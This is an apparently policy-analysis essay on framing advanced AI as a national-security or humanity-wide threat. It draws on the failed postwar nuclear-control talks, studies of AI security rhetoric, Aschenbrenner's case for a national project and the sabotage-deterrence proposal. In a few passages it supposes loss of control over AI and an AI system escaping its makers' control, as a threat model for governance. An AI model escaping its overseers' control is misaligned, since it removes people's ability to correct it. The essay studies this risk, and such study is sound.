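All three conditions held after the Second World War. In its first resolution, in January 1946, the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it for plans to eliminate atomic weapons. In March a committee reporting to the American secretary of state proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. According to NIPP's *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025), the authority would have taken every technology needed to make nuclear weapons out of national control, while still letting countries benefit from nuclear power.

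Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the commission on 14 June, and he described the stakes as universal. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he said (quoted in Lewis Jones, 2025, *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*). But he had changed the terms of the March proposal. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

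Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that countries would ban and destroy the weapons first and settle inspection afterwards. The Soviet Union would not accept Baruch's order because it would have been left without a bomb while the Americans still had theirs, and the United States would not accept Gromyko's because it would have had to disarm before anybody could check what the Soviets were building.

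Each country's actions at home matched its fears. In July the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. That summer Congress barred the government by law from sharing atomic information that might help others build weapons. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan needed Soviet consent and never got it. The Soviets tested a bomb in 1949.

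*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* says that President Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control of nuclear weapons, and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely recognised, armies and alliances had formed around the weapons, making them much harder to give up. AI could follow the same course if governments wait for agreement about the danger while their armed forces and economies come to depend on the technology.

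### Whether the framing caused the failures

Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, months before the UN commission existed, and a better speech is unlikely to have changed his mind. Rivalry can lead governments both to talk about national security and to reject limits. When it does, the talk is mostly a result of the rivalry rather than a cause of the rejection. Sears's theory allows for this because it includes the balance of power among its conditions, but framing then explains less of the outcome.

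Some of the successes may also have happened because the danger was easier to prevent. Chemical companies could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but no government had a substitute for the atomic bomb. Sears's definition of success requires states to reduce the danger, so a problem that is easy to solve will tend to look like a case of successful persuasion.

Some of the classifications are debatable too. Belfield asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union violated it by building the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also suggests adding the control of anti-ballistic missiles as a success. If the convention were reclassified as a failure and missile control were added, there would still be four successes, though not the same four, out of eleven cases. Sears classified AI before the Bletchley summit of November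 2023, but the summit's declaration, which set no budgets or limits, probably wouldn't have met his standard for success.

In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) say that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has failed. They blame policymakers' habit of "eternalizing" such threats, which seems to mean treating them as a permanent condition of life. They argue that the division of the world into sovereign states encourages this habit, and they find it in both the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks between 1987 and 1992. A leader who thinks a danger will always exist has little reason to use political capital to end it.

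Sears's cases are therefore decent evidence that great-power rivalry makes appeals to humanity fail, but much weaker evidence that advocates could overcome the rivalry by choosing different words.

### Catastrophe and adversaries in American writing on AI

Americans who write about AI security use both kinds of language. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 "speech acts" (documents and statements from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the press). They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "regulation" and "adversary", and counted how often each appeared and which appeared together.

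Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguished threat-based language, used to name an enemy and call for urgent, exceptional measures, from risk-based language, used to describe conditions that could lead to harm and call for precautions and regulation. They found both in government documents. In Biden's 2023 executive order, "regulation" made up 20% of the codes and "militarization" less than 2%. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, "regulation" made up 3% and "militarization" 11%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. They thought the difference came mainly from the institutions' different jobs. They also noticed more threat-based language under Trump's first administration than under Biden's, but had too few documents to be confident of a pattern.

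Scientists were more likely to speak for humanity as a whole. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AI scientists at international meetings called for global rules in calmer terms.

The study's most useful figures for present purposes are the counts of codes that appeared together.

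| Code | Appearances with "catastrophic" | Appearances with "adversary" |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 0 | 18 |

Writers who discussed catastrophe also tended to discuss control and regulation, while those who discussed adversaries focused on military uses. Some of this reflects who was writing, since scientists favour rules and defence officials think about weapons. The counts also measure only what speakers said, whereas under the theory a security claim succeeds when audiences accept it. Still, the counts suggest that "AI is a security issue" is two messages, and that the one about adversaries rarely leads to a discussion of regulation.

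*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people put up little resistance to claims about abstract threats when they have no direct experience that contradicts them. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals has such experience, but nobody outside a classified programme can compare the official description of a secret military system with the real one. The paper adds that governments would make securitization easier by moving advanced development into classified programmes. If so, the public would be most likely to accept the claims about AI's dangers that are hardest to check.

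### Aschenbrenner's case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who founded an AI investment firm, made the most influential argument for treating advanced AI as a matter of national security. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. He expected the American government to take charge of development through an effort like the Manhattan Project, and he supported this.

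Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control seriously, and argued that a lead over China makes caution possible. A country one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months on safety at the most dangerous stage, but a country only two months ahead couldn't. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, because its leading team takes more precautions when its lead is larger. Aschenbrenner also wanted much better protection against theft of AI models, a measure that even his critics tend to favour.

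His critics reply that the essay helps to create the race it predicts. It mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and three of its seven uses of "existential" describe the race with China. It dismisses a pause in a few words without explaining why one couldn't work. If Washington acts as if its survival depends on being first, Beijing has good reason to do the same, which would shrink the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety work.

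Critics can also argue from history that a government organised to win a race may not slow down when it gets ahead. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb, which removed the original reason for hurrying. The Manhattan Project carried on at full speed, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because of the discovery.

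Parts of the American government moved towards Aschenbrenner's position. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that "hostile foreign adversaries" were turning AI into a weapon. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once politicians equate leading in AI with national security, they have an almost irresistible argument against meaningful regulation. Companies have used this argument too. Amazon told the White House in 2025 that open markets and "technological dynamism" best served national security.

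### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) tried to turn national fear into a reason for restraint. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, arguing that rivals would try to stop it. A state that saw another about to gain overwhelming power, or about to lose control of its AI, could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even by bombing data centres. The paper called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Its strategy also included export controls and other measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and investment in chip factories and military strength to keep the United States competitive.

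The proposal relies on national self-interest, so it doesn't require leaders to care about humanity. A Chinese leader would want to stop a reckless American project because it might kill Chinese people or give Washington dominance, and an American president would want to stop a reckless Chinese project for the same reasons. The proposal therefore avoids the obstacle that caused most of Sears's cases to fail.

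Declaring AI catastrophe a security threat also has dangers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count a pre-emptive strike on data centres as one of the worst possible results of treating AI as a security matter, but Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on the threat of such strikes to keep the peace. Deterrence would also fail if a state could hide its progress, or if rivals couldn't agree on what justified an attack. Missile launches are easy to recognise, but a training run that will produce superintelligence may look much like one that will produce a slightly better chatbot.

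### Secrecy, emergency powers and the claim to speak for humanity

Supporters of the security approach accept some of these dangers because they think nothing else moves states quickly. The United States built an atomic bomb about three years after it began the Manhattan Project, and created the Department of Homeland Security within 15 months of September 11. Belfield considers securitization dangerous but accepts that it may be necessary to motivate action and cooperation. Some supporters also hope security officials can persuade politicians who dismiss AI safety as a progressive cause. Other concerns can sometimes move states quickly too. Congress passed the 2026 data-centre law in under three months out of concern for electricity bills, but voters notice higher bills directly, which is not true of the risk of AI catastrophe.

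Declaring AI catastrophe a security threat lets governments act faster, but with less scrutiny. *Climate Change and Global Security* (Martin, 2022) describes a common objection that securitization expands executive power, brings secrecy and suspends individual rights. For AI, secrecy would also make the danger harder to measure. Outside researchers find many of the faults in today's systems, and a classified project would exclude most of these researchers. Its managers could then dismiss an alarming test result in private, as TEPCO set aside its own tsunami estimate.

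Speaking for humanity instead of the nation doesn't solve this. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that protecting "humanity" could in practice mean rule by "a global security elite" that keeps existing inequalities in place. Powerful states would probably decide what humanity's interests are. Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats, which are direct and looming, from risks, which can be uncertain and distant. If governments treat risks as security matters, security measures could spread further than anyone wanted. As an example of where this could lead, they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered worldwide surveillance as a defence against destructive technologies. The risk that somebody will build dangerous AI could last as long as people have computers, and so could any emergency powers that governments justified by it.

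Opponents of regulation can use security language too. In *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!*, McLaren and Corry (2023) found people describing climate policies, rather than climate change, as the threat to their society's existence. People who say that AI safety rules would hand the future to China likewise present the rules as the threat.

Even apocalyptic language may not produce the drastic measures its users hope for. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people discuss military AI and nuclear weapons, found that such language increasingly goes with managing risks and limiting the spread of weapons, at the expense of disarmament or bans.

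### When security status would raise the value of prevention

A government that treats AI as a security issue may put more weight on catastrophe, on defeat by a rival, or on both. It will hold back from racing when

(weight on catastrophe) × (risk added by racing) × (loss from catastrophe) > (weight on defeat) × (fall in the chance of defeat) × (loss from defeat)

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 and defeat a loss of 10. Suppose also that racing raises the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points and lowers the risk of defeat by 30 points.

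| What security status changes | Catastrophe side | Defeat side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | Race |
| Doubles both weights | 4 | 6 | Race |
| Doubles the weight on defeat only | 2 | 6 | Race |
| Doubles the weight on catastrophe only | 4 | 3 | Hold back |

General alarm about AI therefore does not change the race. The race changes only if leaders become more worried about catastrophe relative to losing, and that depends on which danger they are warned about. A warning that an AI system might escape its makers' control is more likely to have this effect than a warning that China might steal it.

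The calculation is different for measures that don't slow a country down. Testing models for help with biological weapons, or screening orders for dangerous DNA, costs money but gives a rival almost no advantage, so the right-hand side is close to zero and any extra weight on catastrophe helps. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that measures like these protect other countries too, even when a government adopts them for selfish reasons. Similarly, a government might tighten security around AI models to stop China copying American ones, which could also keep them away from terrorists.

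Many useful rules don't need security status. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare the reporting duties in Biden's order with ordinary requirements for aircraft and medicines. They think a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. It would also need a way to verify that its rivals accepted the same limits. With verification, a government that abandoned restraint would barely reduce its chance of defeat, so verification favours restraint more than any speech does.

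A security label also doesn't guarantee money. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and then planned a flat budget for it until 2030. When an agency does get money, the effect depends on what it has to achieve. A defence department ordered to stay ahead of China could spend a much larger AI budget in ways that make a catastrophe more likely.

Biological weapons are the most encouraging precedent. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969 because he judged that doing so was in the national interest. Officials feared that the work would help adversaries acquire such weapons, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. An international convention followed in 1972. But leaders who expect AI to decide the balance of power won't give it up as easily as a weapon they hardly needed. The convention also had no inspectors,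 so the Soviet Union could sign it and keep building its own programme in secret.
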